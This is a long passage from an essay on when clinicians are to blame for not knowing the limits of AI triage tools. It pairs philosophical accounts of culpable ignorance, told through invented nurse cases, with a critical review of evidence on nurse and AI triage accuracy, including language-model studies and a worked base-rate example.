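If the argument works, most blame for ignorant mistakes is unjustified, though its defenders disagree slightly about why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that Zimmerman and Levy think people seldom neglect a precaution while believing they ought to take it. Rosen argues that we can hardly ever tell whether they did. A nurse who sees a notice about the triage tool may think "I ought to read this now" and then persuade herself that restocking the trolley matters more. By the time she closes the message, she has changed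 her mind, so she is not acting against her own judgement. An observer couldn't distinguish her from a nurse who still believed she should read it, and she might not be sure herself.

The argument appeals to a sense of fairness that is hard to dismiss. Levy (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance*, says that we can reasonably expect people to take an opportunity to learn something only when they judge that they should. If nothing has suggested to a nurse that the triage software might have changed, it is difficult to say what should have prompted her to check.

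But the argument also favours people who don't think about their duties. Suppose one nurse worries about the tool's weaknesses and reads nearly every notice, but one evening skips one while telling herself that she shouldn't. Another has never thought about the subject and has read none. On this argument, only the conscientious nurse is to blame, because only she has knowingly done wrong. Rosen can rightly say that a person who deliberately stays ignorant has also knowingly done wrong, but that doesn't cover the thoughtless nurse, who hasn't decided to avoid anything.

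Some philosophers accept most of the argument but relax its last step. They hold that a person can be to blame if she believes her act is wrong, even if she isn't consciously thinking so at the time. Alexander Guerrero goes further and argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead with it. This would cover a nurse who suspects there are notices she hasn't seen and carries on regardless, but not one who has never wondered whether she has missed any.

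### What the person could reasonably have done

People often know that they are putting off something they ought to do. They feel guilty about it, and sometimes they say so. In response to Rosen's claim that we can't tell when people have knowingly done wrong, FitzPatrick imagines a doctor who knows that she forgets to double-check charts but is too embarrassed to ask anyone to back her up. If she also hides her forgetfulness, that is good evidence that she knew better. A hospital investigating a mistake can look for this kind of evidence.

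This reply leaves all five steps of the argument intact, so people who really didn't know better would still be excused. For them, FitzPatrick rejects the requirement of a knowing wrong and asks instead what they could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid or correct their ignorance. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his methods are acceptable and dismisses anyone who objects. Potter has never thought "I ought to consider this criticism" and then refused to, so on Rosen's account he is blameless. Yet as a businessman he knows how foolish it is to rely on a single group of analysts with an interest in the answer. He could have applied the same standard to his moral opinions, and people around him would have helped.

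FitzPatrick concludes that a person's ignorance is culpable when two conditions hold. First, she could reasonably have been expected, given her abilities and the opportunities available to her, to take steps that would have prevented or corrected it. Second, she failed to take those steps, either knowingly or through the culpable exercise of a vice such as laziness, overconfidence, dismissiveness or a lack of curiosity.

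A nurse could be in Potter's position. She looks up every unfamiliar drug before giving it, because she knows that drugs can harm patients in ways that aren't obvious. She reads nothing about the triage software, because she thinks all messages about computers waste her time. She has never thought she was neglecting a duty. But she already applies the right standard to drugs, and only her contempt for computers stops her from applying it to the software.

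Levy objects that people like Potter don't see their vices as vices. Potter thinks the criticisms are silly, so he has no reason he could recognise to take them seriously, and Levy thinks it unreasonable to expect him to. This objection is a stronger defence of Potter than of the nurse. Potter would have to revise his moral outlook, but the nurse already believes that anyone using something on patients should know its dangers. She only has to notice that the software can be dangerous too. If her hospital had introduced the tool by telling staff that it was always right, she would have a much better excuse.

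### Abilities left unused

In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that FitzPatrick still requires too much for blame. Rosen's surgeon may be careful and modest, with none of the vices on the list, and may simply have forgotten to check the chart. Rudy thinks people would still blame the surgeon and wouldn't accept "I never even thought about it" as an excuse.

Rudy traces the trouble to the idea of control behind Zimmerman and Rosen's argument, which is that people directly control only what they do on purpose and with full awareness. Nobody remembers or notices things on purpose, so nobody would directly control their own ignorance. Rudy proposes instead that a person controls something if she has the abilities needed to bring it about and a fair opportunity to use them. The surgeon was able to remember the chart and nothing got in her way, so she is directly to blame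 for forgetting it, whether or not there was an earlier moment when she knew better.

In another of Rudy's examples, the person hasn't even neglected a routine. Jill is baking for a small children's party and rings the other parents to ask about allergies. One father tells her that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill turns to other jobs, forgets, and puts nuts in the cake. She isn't a forgetful person, so she had no duty to write the allergy down or ask someone to remind her. Rudy still holds her responsible because she could have remembered and has no excuse for forgetting. But he thinks people who do wrong in ignorance are less to blame than people who do it knowingly.

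Rudy proposes assuming that an apparently normal adult had an ability she didn't use, unless there is evidence to the contrary. That evidence might be damage to her memory, her record in similar situations, or her circumstances. For example, if the surgeon is exhausted from working her third twelve-hour shift in a row because her hospital is so short of money, she hasn't had a fair opportunity.

The difficulty is that abilities like these sometimes fail. Suppose a triage nurse notices nine times out of ten when a medicine is hiding a fast heart rate. She has the ability, but it will fail her with one in ten such patients, whatever she intends. Levy argues along these lines that if chance decides whether she notices on a given occasion, nobody can reasonably expect her to. Rudy concedes that he has no decisive argument against the stricter idea of control. He is writing for people who want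 to keep at least some of their ordinary judgements of blame, and readers content to give them up needn't accept his view.

Professional training weakens Levy's objection but doesn't remove it. Nurses practise noticing things so that what they notice depends less on chance, and a profession can reasonably expect its members to have practised. A nurse who has kept up her training and misses one heart rate blunted by medication during a long night is hardly blameworthy. If she misses most of them because she has stopped asking what medicines patients take, she can't attribute that to chance.

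The nurse in the invented case missed two things, the maker's warning and the significance of the beta-blocker. On all of these views, she is not culpable for missing the warning if her hospital had never told her the website existed. She did know what beta-blockers do, however, and the patient was in front of her. On Rudy's view, she is somewhat to blame for not making the connection, provided that the department wasn't in chaos. For FitzPatrick, her blame would depend on whether she had grown complacent about the software. Rosen would excuse her unless she had thought of checking the medicines and decided not to bother, or had knowingly let herself fall into bad habits.

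### Four nurses and one warning

Now imagine four nurses at four other hospitals that use the same tool. Each hospital has promised to pass on the maker's warning about patients over 75 with vague complaints. Each nurse, unaware of the warning, accepts the tool's level 4 rating for a 79-year-old who feels weak. This time, nothing else about the patients gives the nurses reason to doubt it.

Ruth received the warning by email and deleted it unopened. Owen's hospital never sent it to him, because someone had left his name off the mailing list. Priya received it in a week when the hospital's systems sent her 400 automatic alerts, which would have taken almost seven hours to read at a minute each. Tomas wondered whether the tool had any known problems, searched the hospital's internal website and asked the charge nurse. He found nothing, because the hospital had filed the warning under the product's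 old name.

The four nurses know equally little about the tool's fault, and their patients have the same need for a nurse who knows more. On Goldberg's account, all four may have fallen short of what others could expect. Any difference in blame has to come from how each came to be ignorant. The table shows whether each nurse is to blame for not knowing, on each of the three views.

| Nurse | Zimmerman and Rosen: only a knowing wrong makes ignorance culpable | FitzPatrick: a vice can also make it culpable | Rudy: an unused ability can make it culpable |
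|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth deleted the warning unopened | Only if she believed that she ought to read it | Yes, if she was lazy or dismissive | Yes, if she could have seen that it mattered |
| Owen never received it | No | No | No |
| Priya had 400 alerts that week | Only if she knowingly neglected them | No, if the volume alone explains it | No, if the volume left her no fair chance |
| Tomas searched and found nothing | No | No | No |

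The three views differ most over Ruth. If she thought "I really should read that" when she saw the subject line and deleted the message anyway, she can be blamed on all three views. If she automatically deletes every message about software, Rosen has to excuse her unless she knowingly fell into the habit, while FitzPatrick can blame her for being dismissive. If she wasn't dismissive and just mistook the message for an advertisement, only Rudy can blame her, and only if she had the means to tell the difference. She would have had them if the subject line read "Safety warning: triage of older patients", but not if it read "Version 4.2 now available".

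FitzPatrick's and Rudy's verdicts on Ruth are more convincing than Rosen's. Ruth had the warning in her inbox, and opening it would have taken a few seconds. Her job requires her to read safety information about the things she uses on patients. It would be odd if she escaped all blame because she never considered whether that duty covered the software. Her state of mind still affects how much blame she deserves, since knowingly ignoring a safety warning is worse than misjudging an email.

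Owen and Tomas are blameless on every view, for different reasons. Owen had no chance to read the warning and no sign that he was missing one, like the doctor whose nurse threw out the supplement. If he had heard colleagues discussing such warnings and never asked why he didn't get them, his case would be closer to Ruth's. Tomas did what a conscientious nurse would do, but his next patient will be in the same danger until someone tells him about the warning.

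Whether Priya is blameworthy depends on how long she has been overloaded and whether she reported it. If the 400 alerts arrived in one bad week, the volume excuses her on all three views. If that many arrive every week, the volume still excuses her for missing this particular warning, but she must have realised by now that she was missing some, and she could have told her manager that she wasn't keeping up. A nurse who knows this and says nothing for months, because she doesn't want to look slow, resembles FitzPatrick's forgetful doctor who never arranged a backup. Even Rosen could then blame her, since she knew that she ought to speak up. If she did tell her manager and nothing changed, the manager needs to explain why.

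What an investigator asked in one of these cases would therefore depend on which view they held. On Rosen's view, they would ask what the nurse was thinking when she missed the warning, which is the hardest to find out and the easiest to misreport. On FitzPatrick's, they would ask about her usual attitude to such messages. On Rudy's, they would look mainly at her circumstances, such as how many alerts she had, how they were labelled and how long she had been on shift. Hospitals keep records of most of that.

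### Two careless nurses, one injured patient

Ruth's colleague Hanna deleted the same warning on the same evening for the same reason. A week later, each accepts a level 4 rating for a weak 79-year-old. Ruth's patient has a serious infection and collapses in the waiting room, while Hanna's has slept badly and goes home well. Many people would blame Ruth more, although she was no more careless than Hanna. Philosophers call it moral luck when something outside a person's control seems to affect how much blame she deserves.

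In her article, Smith asks whether a culpably ignorant person is to blame for the later act as well as for the "benighting" act that caused the ignorance. On the liberal position, culpable ignorance fully excuses the later act, so Ruth and Hanna are equally to blame, and only for deleting the warning. On the conservative position it doesn't excuse the later act at all, and on the moderate position it partly excuses it.

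Neither the conservative nor the moderate position alone implies that Ruth is more blameworthy than Hanna. Both nurses accepted the rating on the same information, for patients who looked alike, so if the risk made accepting it wrong, it was wrong in both cases. Blaming Ruth more requires the further claim that harm itself increases blame. But if no patient over 75 with a vague complaint had come to Hanna's desk, she would never have gone on to accept the rating, and she would be less blameworthy on both positions purely because of who happened to fall ill that week.

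Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, explains why Smith finds the liberal position hard to escape. On Smith's account, a person is to blame for a wrong act only if it arose from a reprehensible set of desires and aversions. Goodrich's example is Anne, a lifeguard who slipped out of her training for a cigarette, knowing she might miss something important. She missed the method for resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and uses the adult method, and the infant dies. Anne's motives during the rescue were admirable, so on Smith's account she can be blamed for the cigarette break but not for the death.

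Goodrich believes that Anne is partly to blame for the death. The defence of this view starts with wrongdoing, which makes a person blameworthy unless they have a good enough excuse. Good motives matter because they can supply that excuse. When we judge whether Anne's excuse is good enough, we can look beyond the rescue. This makes the moderate position coherent, though Goodrich doesn't claim that liberals have to accept it.

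Ruth and Hanna acted equally badly, but they have different things to answer for. Ruth owes her patient an apology and an honest account of what went wrong, while Hanna has no injured patient. That difference can explain why Ruth's position feels so much worse, without implying that an infection she couldn't see made her a more careless nurse.

The impulse to blame her more may also be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about cases in which someone forgets something important and harm follows. Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert argue that people see the bad result, wrongly infer that the person didn't care, and blame the person for not caring. In 2019, Samuel Murray and colleagues published evidence against this, finding that people's judgements depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. If they are right, people can judge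 such cases by roughly the standard Rudy recommends, at least when someone clearly describes the opportunity to them. But after a real collapse in a waiting room, investigators know the outcome from the start and have to reconstruct the opportunity.

Negligence law focuses on harm because it exists largely to compensate injured people. A hospital that wants to find carelessness has no such reason to wait for an injury. If it investigates only when a patient collapses, it will find Ruth but miss Hanna and everyone else who deleted the warning. It could learn more by checking how many of its triage nurses have opened a warning a few days after it is sent.

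## What is known about the limits of AI triage tools

Clinicians can only know about faults that someone has found, so what they ought to know about triage tools depends partly on what researchers have measured. Researchers also need to compare a tool's mistakes with those nurses make without it, because the tool may still make fewer.

### How often nurses mistriage patients

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. By their count, nurses mistriaged 32.2 per cent of these patients, overtriaging 28.9 per cent and undertriaging 3.3 per cent.

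Five million records were too many to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that a computer could use to identify mistriage from the care each patient later received. A patient at level 3 counted as undertriaged if they later needed, for example, a ventilator or one of a list of critical drugs. A patient at level 2 or 3 counted as overtriaged if they used fewer than two types of resource. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the computer's classifications agreed with them 96 per cent of the time.

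Like other measures based on later events, these rules take little account of pain or confusion. If a nurse correctly puts a patient in severe pain at level 2 and he goes home after one normal scan, the rules count this as overtriage. The study also used a narrower category, "meaningful" overtriage, for patients at level 2 or 3 who needed no resources. Only about 7 per cent of visits fell into it. Meaningful undertriage, mostly patients at level 3 or 4 who turned out to need critical treatment, made up about 1 per cent of visits.

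Undertriage looks rare in these figures mainly because few patients are critically ill. Nurses put only 65.9 per cent of the patients who needed critical treatment at level 1 or 2, and specificity was 83.4 per cent. Nguyen's figure of 89.5 per cent, for Boston patients in their late seventies, was based only on deaths and intensive care, whereas the Californian figure was based on a longer list of treatments, so the gap may be due as much to the outcomes counted as to the nurses. A maker could choose among several baselines to make its tool look better than nurses.

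After adjusting for vital signs, existing illnesses and other differences, Sax and colleagues found that nurses were 34 per cent less likely to undertriage patients aged 80 and over than patients aged 18 to 29. The invented case might suggest the opposite, that nurses, like the tool, tend to miss older people. The study's method could miss some errors like the one in the invented case. If a nurse overlooked an older patient's new confusion and assigned her to level 3, the patient would count as correctly triaged unless she needed one of the listed treatments. Even so, the result is a good reason not to guess which patients a nurse or a tool will triage wrongly.

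The risk of undertriage was 18.5 per cent higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the rate of undertriage varied threefold between departments. All the departments used version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the Emergency Nurses Association has since replaced with version 5, so current rates may differ.

### TriageGO before and after

Levin and colleagues take their TriageGO figures from an earlier study by Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care*. It covered 174,648 visits to three departments in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each one adopted the tool.

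The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The three departments also handled 9.6 per cent more visits, without extra staff or space according to Levin and colleagues. The share of patients at level 3, the crowded middle of the scale, fell from 48.8 to 39.7 per cent.

The change at the top of the scale is harder to interpret. The published counts imply that nurses put 22,769 patients at level 1 or 2 before the tool arrived and 22,721 afterwards, although total visits had risen by almost 8,000. The share of patients at these levels fell from 27.3 to 24.9 per cent. Nurses may have overestimated urgency less often, the extra visitors may have had mostly minor problems, or nurses may have begun to miss some patients who needed urgent care. Shorter stays can't show which explanation is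 right, because a department can become faster and still make urgent patients wait too long. Answering the question would require a count of the gravely ill patients assigned to levels 3 to 5 in each period.

A before-and-after comparison on its own also cannot separate the tool's effects from those of anything else that changed at about the same time. The roll-out began on 19 May 2021 and finished on 4 April 2023. For a department that switched on either date, the study would have compared a mostly winter half-year with a mostly summer one, and emergency departments see different illnesses in winter. For a department that switched on the earlier date, the "before" period would also have included a pandemic winter. Because the three sites started at different times, one local event is unlikely to explain a change at all of them. Statistical adjustment removes some of the other differences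 between the periods, but Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured ones may remain. A comparison with similar departments that did not use the tool over the same months would have been better.

The original study also compared nurses who often agreed with the tool to those who seldom did. This comparison can't show that agreeing makes a nurse more accurate, because nobody randomly assigned the nurses to agree or disagree. If those who agreed more often were also more accurate, the tool may have corrected their mistakes. But good nurses and a good tool would often reach the same answer independently. Nurses on quieter shifts might also see more of the straightforward patients about whom everyone agrees.

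Several of the people who produced this evidence stand to gain from it. Johns Hopkins University, where the tool originated, and two authors, Levin and Hinson, are entitled to royalties. Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells TriageGO, funded the economic analysis, and two more authors report research funding from another Danaher company. In that analysis, the estimated increase in the three departments' operating margin was $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how costs were counted. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a hospital judging whether the tool is safe for its patients could be more confident in them if independent researchers had repeated the study elsewhere.

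### A mortality result that is hard to believe

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Between 10 October and 1 November 2024, the study divided 18,000 adults at one Istanbul hospital equally among the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the Manchester scale and Infermedica, a program that asks about symptoms and suggests an urgency level. The odds of dying in the department were 61 per cent lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale, and 39 per cent lower than with the ESI. If this were right, hospitals that use the Manchester scale would have an urgent reason to replace it.

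The first difficulty with Boğa's result is the number of deaths it implies. Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, who are the most likely to die in an emergency department. Yet the odds ratio for the comparison with the Manchester scale has a narrow confidence interval, from 0.32 to 0.47. With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow implies around 500 deaths in total, or roughly 3 per cent of the Infermedica group and 6 or 7 per cent of the Manchester group. In the Californian departments that Sax and colleagues studied, which didn't turn away the sickest patients, only about 1.3 per cent of visits led to intensive care.

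The error and satisfaction figures are also puzzling. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group, but the results table gives errors out of 6,000, with a rate of 0.93 per cent for Infermedica. No whole number of charts out of 300 produces that percentage. Patients rated their satisfaction out of ten, and all the scores were 8 to 10 for Infermedica, 7 to 9 for the ESI and 6 to 8 for the Manchester scale. The reported spread matches an even split between the three scores in each group, which is very unlikely with thousands of real patients.

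The study's design is also unclear, because the paper describes patients as randomised but calls the study observational. An ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. The committee waived individual consent on the grounds that the study involved only standard care, but the hospital normally used a three-colour triage scale, which was not one of the three systems tested.

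Boğa declares no ties to the makers and repeatedly warns against concluding that the software caused the differences. The inconsistencies make the mortality difference too unreliable to guide anyone's choice of tool, at least until independent researchers have examined the data, but they don't show how the figures came about. A triage nurse can't reasonably be expected to work out the number of deaths from a confidence interval. She is more likely to hear that a trial of 18,000 patients found fewer deaths with AI, and to trust her own hospital's software more as a result, even if it is a different product.

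### What language models do with a conversation

Studies often score language models using quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how closely the models' triage levels agree with the reference levels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Confusing level 1 with level 5 lowers the score far more than being off by one level.

AI triage tools can score highly on completed notes. Wong tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital, for which senior nurses had agreed on the correct triage level. The model scored 0.801 from the note alone and 0.902 when also given passages from guidelines and past cases. The senior nurses' agreement with one another was 0.887. The added material cut the number of overtriaged patients from 68 to 30 but hardly changed the number undertriaged, which fell from four to three.

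Wong also compared the ratings with patients' outcomes. Of 226 patients with a known outcome, 130 had a serious course. DeepSeek-V3 with the added material had rated 124 of them as high-risk, compared with 117 for the nurses originally on duty. The difference of seven patients is small and comes from one hospital. The system also worked from notes by those nurses, who had questioned the patients, measured their vital signs and decided which remarks to record. The study therefore supports using the system to check a nurse's rating more than it supports letting software do the interview.

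In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, published in September 2026, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested how six models triage patients without a finished note. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two sizes of Gemma 4 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. The researchers gave each model a conversation between a nurse and a patient in five growing portions and asked for a triage level after each. The first portion was four turns long and contained the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming.

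With complete hospital records, the six models scored between 0.592 and 0.701, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. All six did worse with conversations. Their agreement with the correct triage level was about as good after four turns as at the end of the conversation, and sometimes better.

To find out why, the researchers altered the conversations. Deleting turns from the middle barely changed the ratings, but deleting the first four lowered agreement by between 0.02 and 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and agreement stayed lower until those turns reappeared. The models had evidently settled on a triage level based on the chief complaint. They could still identify later danger signs when asked, but the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on in the four models where the researchers could measure it. Turning on extended reasoning didn't solve the problem.

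The researchers also let the models choose when to decide. On 50 of the conversations, the best model, the larger Gemma 4, scored 0.295, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. Three expert clinicians, who tended to wait longer before deciding, scored between 0.887 and 0.943.

One limitation is that the conversations were artificial, since privacy rules make real ones hard to obtain. Language models wrote 425 of them from real records, and two clinicians wrote another 50. But the ratings stopped improving early in both sets, and the clinicians' high scores show that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level. A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested general models with the ESI rules in their instructions, not a finished product with access to guidelines and past cases. The maker of such a product may have solved the problem,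 but a good score on completed notes wouldn't prove it.

The 79-year-old woman's chief complaint would be "weakness". Several turns later, her daughter might say "she's not herself", which should change the rating. A nurse using a conversational tool built on such a model would have reason to check whether the rating changed after the daughter spoke.

This study also complicates the finding by Hong and colleagues that generative tools lean towards overtriage. The six models tended to place patients towards the middle of the scale. They often moved people with minor problems up to level 2 or 3, but every model also rated some level 1 patients too low, so a tool that usually overtriages can still leave a dying patient in the waiting room. The models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, so asking a second model would give little protection.

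*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study published in *Science*, tested a model from OpenAI's o1 series, which dates from 2024. In the part that used real emergency patients, the model and doctors proposed diagnoses from written records at three points, the earliest of which was triage. News reports in spring 2026 presented the study as showing that AI had beaten doctors at triage, but naming a likely diagnosis is a different task from deciding who can wait. A urinary infection, for example, may need antibiotics within the hour or only a prescription to take home. Srirag and colleagues list the study among those that relied on completed records, so it doesn't resolve their doubts about live conversations.

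### Two thousand arrivals

Even an accurate figure for a tool's performance can mislead a clinician. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people come to an emergency department, and 100 of them are high-acuity patients. A triage tool with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent flags 90 of those 100 patients and misses ten. It also flags 380 of the 1,900 people who could safely have waited.

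Now suppose that 400 of the arrivals are aged 75 or over, and that this group includes 40 of the high-acuity patients and nine of the ten missed patients. Assume that specificity is the same at every age.

| | Aged 75 or over | Under 75 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| High-acuity patients | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| High-acuity patients flagged | 31 | 59 | 90 |
| High-acuity patients missed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
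| Other patients flagged | 72 | 308 | 380 |
| Other patients left unflagged | 288 | 1,232 | 1,520 |
| All unflagged patients | 297 | 1,233 | 1,530 |
| Missed emergencies among the unflagged | 1 in 33 | 1 in 1,233 | 1 in 153 |

Only 90 of the 470 patients the tool flags, or about 19 per cent, are emergencies. A nurse who has heard only that the tool "catches 90 per cent of emergencies" may expect nine flags in ten to be right. A nurse who expects this will soon decide that the tool is useless, and may start ignoring flags that matter.

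Her more dangerous mistake concerns unflagged patients. If she calculates the rate for the whole department, she will find that one unflagged patient in 153 is a missed emergency, and she may apply that rate to everyone. It greatly overstates the risk for younger patients and understates it almost fivefold for older ones, since nine of the 297 unflagged older patients needed urgent care.

Part of that difference would remain even if the tool worked equally well at all ages, because emergencies are more common among older people. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent in both groups, the tool would miss four older patients and six younger ones. Among unflagged patients, that is 4 in 292 older people, or 1 in 73, compared with about 1 in 206 younger people. The rest of the difference comes from the tool, whose sensitivity is 77.5 per cent for older patients and 98.3 per cent for younger ones. A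 nurse could work out the effect of age on risk from her general training, but she couldn't know about the drop in sensitivity unless someone had measured it and told her.

She would not learn this quickly from experience either. If she triages 40 people a shift, she needs 50 shifts to see 2,000. About once every five or six shifts, she would see an older patient whose emergency the tool missed, usually without learning what happened to the patient later. Meanwhile, she would see the tool make sensible suggestions all day. The maker might be unsure too, because catching 31 of only 40 older emergencies in a test is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 62 to 88 per cent.

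A hospital can have good reason to buy the tool despite these limits. Its sensitivity, both overall and for older patients, is well above the 65.9 per cent that Sax and colleagues calculated for nurses, although the figures may not be based on the same standard. Users still need to know that the absence of a warning is less reassuring for some patients than for others.

### Five kinds of limitation

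The faults in these examples concern five things: what a tool predicts, whom its makers tested it on, what information it lacks, which groups it serves worse, and where it fits into the department's work. A clinician can ask about each of these when a hospital introduces a tool that nobody has yet studied closely.

Some triage tools predict something other than urgency. TriageGO, for example, estimates the likelihood of admission. Sax and colleagues found nearly 12,000 visits in which nurses had undertriaged patients who then received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. These patients need help within minutes but may recover quickly and go home the same day. Software could correctly predict that they won't need a hospital bed and still suggest a triage level that leaves them waiting too long. A language model has a related problem if its makers judged it on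 diagnoses, because it can give the correct diagnosis and the wrong triage level.

Results from one set of patients may not hold for another. Levin and colleagues say that TriageGO uses models specific to each site, so figures from three American departments can't be assumed to apply to a fourth. Wong's figures come from a single hospital that follows Hong Kong's own guidelines. Boğa excluded pregnant patients, psychiatric cases and anyone who came more than once, so even flawless data would not have shown how well the tool works for them. A tool's accuracy may also change after installation as the hospital's patients and practices change.

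Some of the relevant facts may never reach the tool. TriageGO's listed inputs don't include medicines, and beta-blockers aren't the only ones that matter. In the Californian study, the risk of undertriage was 30 per cent higher for patients who took insulin or a sulfonylurea, a tablet that also lowers blood sugar. The tool may receive a diagnosis of diabetes from the list of medical problems, but not the patient's treatment. Hong and colleagues report that software can't measure non-verbal cues, and that this makes clinicians reluctant to trust it. Their reluctance seems justified, because a patient's grey skin or vacant expression may be the best evidence that she can't wait. But software can search a long record for a recent stay in intensive care, which a nurse with two minutes per patient may not find. Such stays were also associated with more undertriage by nurses.

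A good average can hide poor results for one group, whether older people, as in the invented 2,000 arrivals, or another group. Srirag and colleagues cite 2025 work by Omar and colleagues in which language models overtriaged patients from marginalised groups, even though their clinical details were the same as other patients'. The Californian nurses both overtriaged and undertriaged Black patients more often than White patients, and a tool trained on such nurses' ratings could reproduce both errors. Clinicians therefore need separate figures for the groups they treat, with enough gravely ill patients in each group to make the figures reliable.

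The harm from a wrong rating depends on how the department uses it. If low-urgency patients go to a separate stream, where staff expect minor problems, a wrong rating can affect who sees a patient as well as when. A nurse who sees the tool's suggestion before forming her own view may also find it harder to disagree with.

Other routines can keep a triage error from delaying care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. When nurses had undertriaged a patient with a tear in the body's main artery, doctors ordered medication 33.3 minutes later than for correctly triaged patients. For bleeding around the brain, the delay was 17.6 minutes. But for a major type of heart attack, undertriage made no statistically significant difference to how soon patients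 had a heart tracing. The researchers think this is because departments quickly perform that test on anyone who might be having a heart attack, whatever their triage level. No such routine covers a woman who is weak and "not herself", so her wait in the invented department depends almost entirely on the number on the screen.

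## How deeply a clinician must understand a tool

A nurse can learn that her triage tool is accurate for most patients without learning anything about how it rates them. Some philosophers hold that clinicians may rely on a tool once good tests have shown that it works. Others think clinicians also need to know something about why it produces its outputs.

### Medicine without explanations

Doctors already use some drugs without knowing how they work, which supports relying on tests to judge an AI tool. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they still aren't sure why it steadies patients' moods. Few people think patients should have refused either drug until someone could explain it.

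Doctors have also made serious mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers once gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. Those people developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died. On this view, a hospital makes a similar mistake, and patients will be harmed, when it picks the less accurate of two triage tools because its workings are easier to follow.

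Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view that they call computational reliabilism. It holds that clinicians are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor needn't follow the calculation, but she needs grounds for thinking the program reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four. Developers can compare its outputs with known answers and experimental data, and they can check whether a result depends on a quirk of the model. The third ground is the program's history of successes and failures in use, and the fourth is experts' assessment of its results against what they know.

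Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace such grounds. Engineers often explain an opaque program by building a second program that shows which facts mattered most to the first. But users then have to trust that the second program describes the first correctly, which may be just as hard to check. This is a good objection to explanations that engineers add afterwards, but it has less force against a model simple enough to read directly, such as a points score that a nurse adds up on paper. Durán and Jongsma introduce their account as one that doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a program is reliable.

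Durán and Jongsma deny that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The program's result doesn't determine which doctor is right. They add that clinicians should learn the limitations of the models they rely on but needn't fully understand the algorithm.

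They also acknowledge that a system may be more reliable in one hospital than in another. Reliability also varies between groups of patients, as in the earlier example of 2,000 arrivals. Whether a nurse should count the tool as reliable for the 79-year-old woman therefore depends on which patients the nurse compares her with. The woman is an emergency patient, is older, has a vague complaint and takes a beta-blocker, and the tool's accuracy may differ for each of these groups. "The tool is reliable" summarizes many separate facts, and a nurse who has learned only the average doesn't yet know how reliable the tool is for patients like this one.

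### When to trust a particular output

Grote (2021), replying to Durán and Jongsma in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, argues that the underlying problem is how physicians can tell whether to trust a system's decisions. He cites studies in which physicians who couldn't judge this, especially inexperienced ones, relied too heavily on the software and made errors by following it. He doesn't conclude that physicians must be able to see inside the software. They and developers can have other evidence about how far to trust an opaque system, such as the system's own reports of its uncertainty. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, suggest that a model that estimates its uncertainty well could withhold its answer when the uncertainty is high.

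Such a feature would be most useful for unusual patients, and the 79-year-old might not count as one. In the data the software receives, she could look like thousands of earlier patients who went home safely, and it would then report little uncertainty. The beta-blocker and the daughter's remark would have raised the uncertainty, but the software never receives them, so the nurse would still have to know what was missing.

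She could also misread the tool's percentages. Suppose a tool built on a neural network, a type of model with many internal weights that training adjusts to fit past examples, displays "level 4: 80 per cent, level 3: 15 per cent, level 2: 5 per cent". The network converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100, even for a patient unlike anyone in the training records. The 80 per cent therefore does not show that the patient closely resembles a typical level 4. She also cannot assume that 80 of every 100 such patients belong at level 4 unless someone has checked the percentages against what happened to patients.

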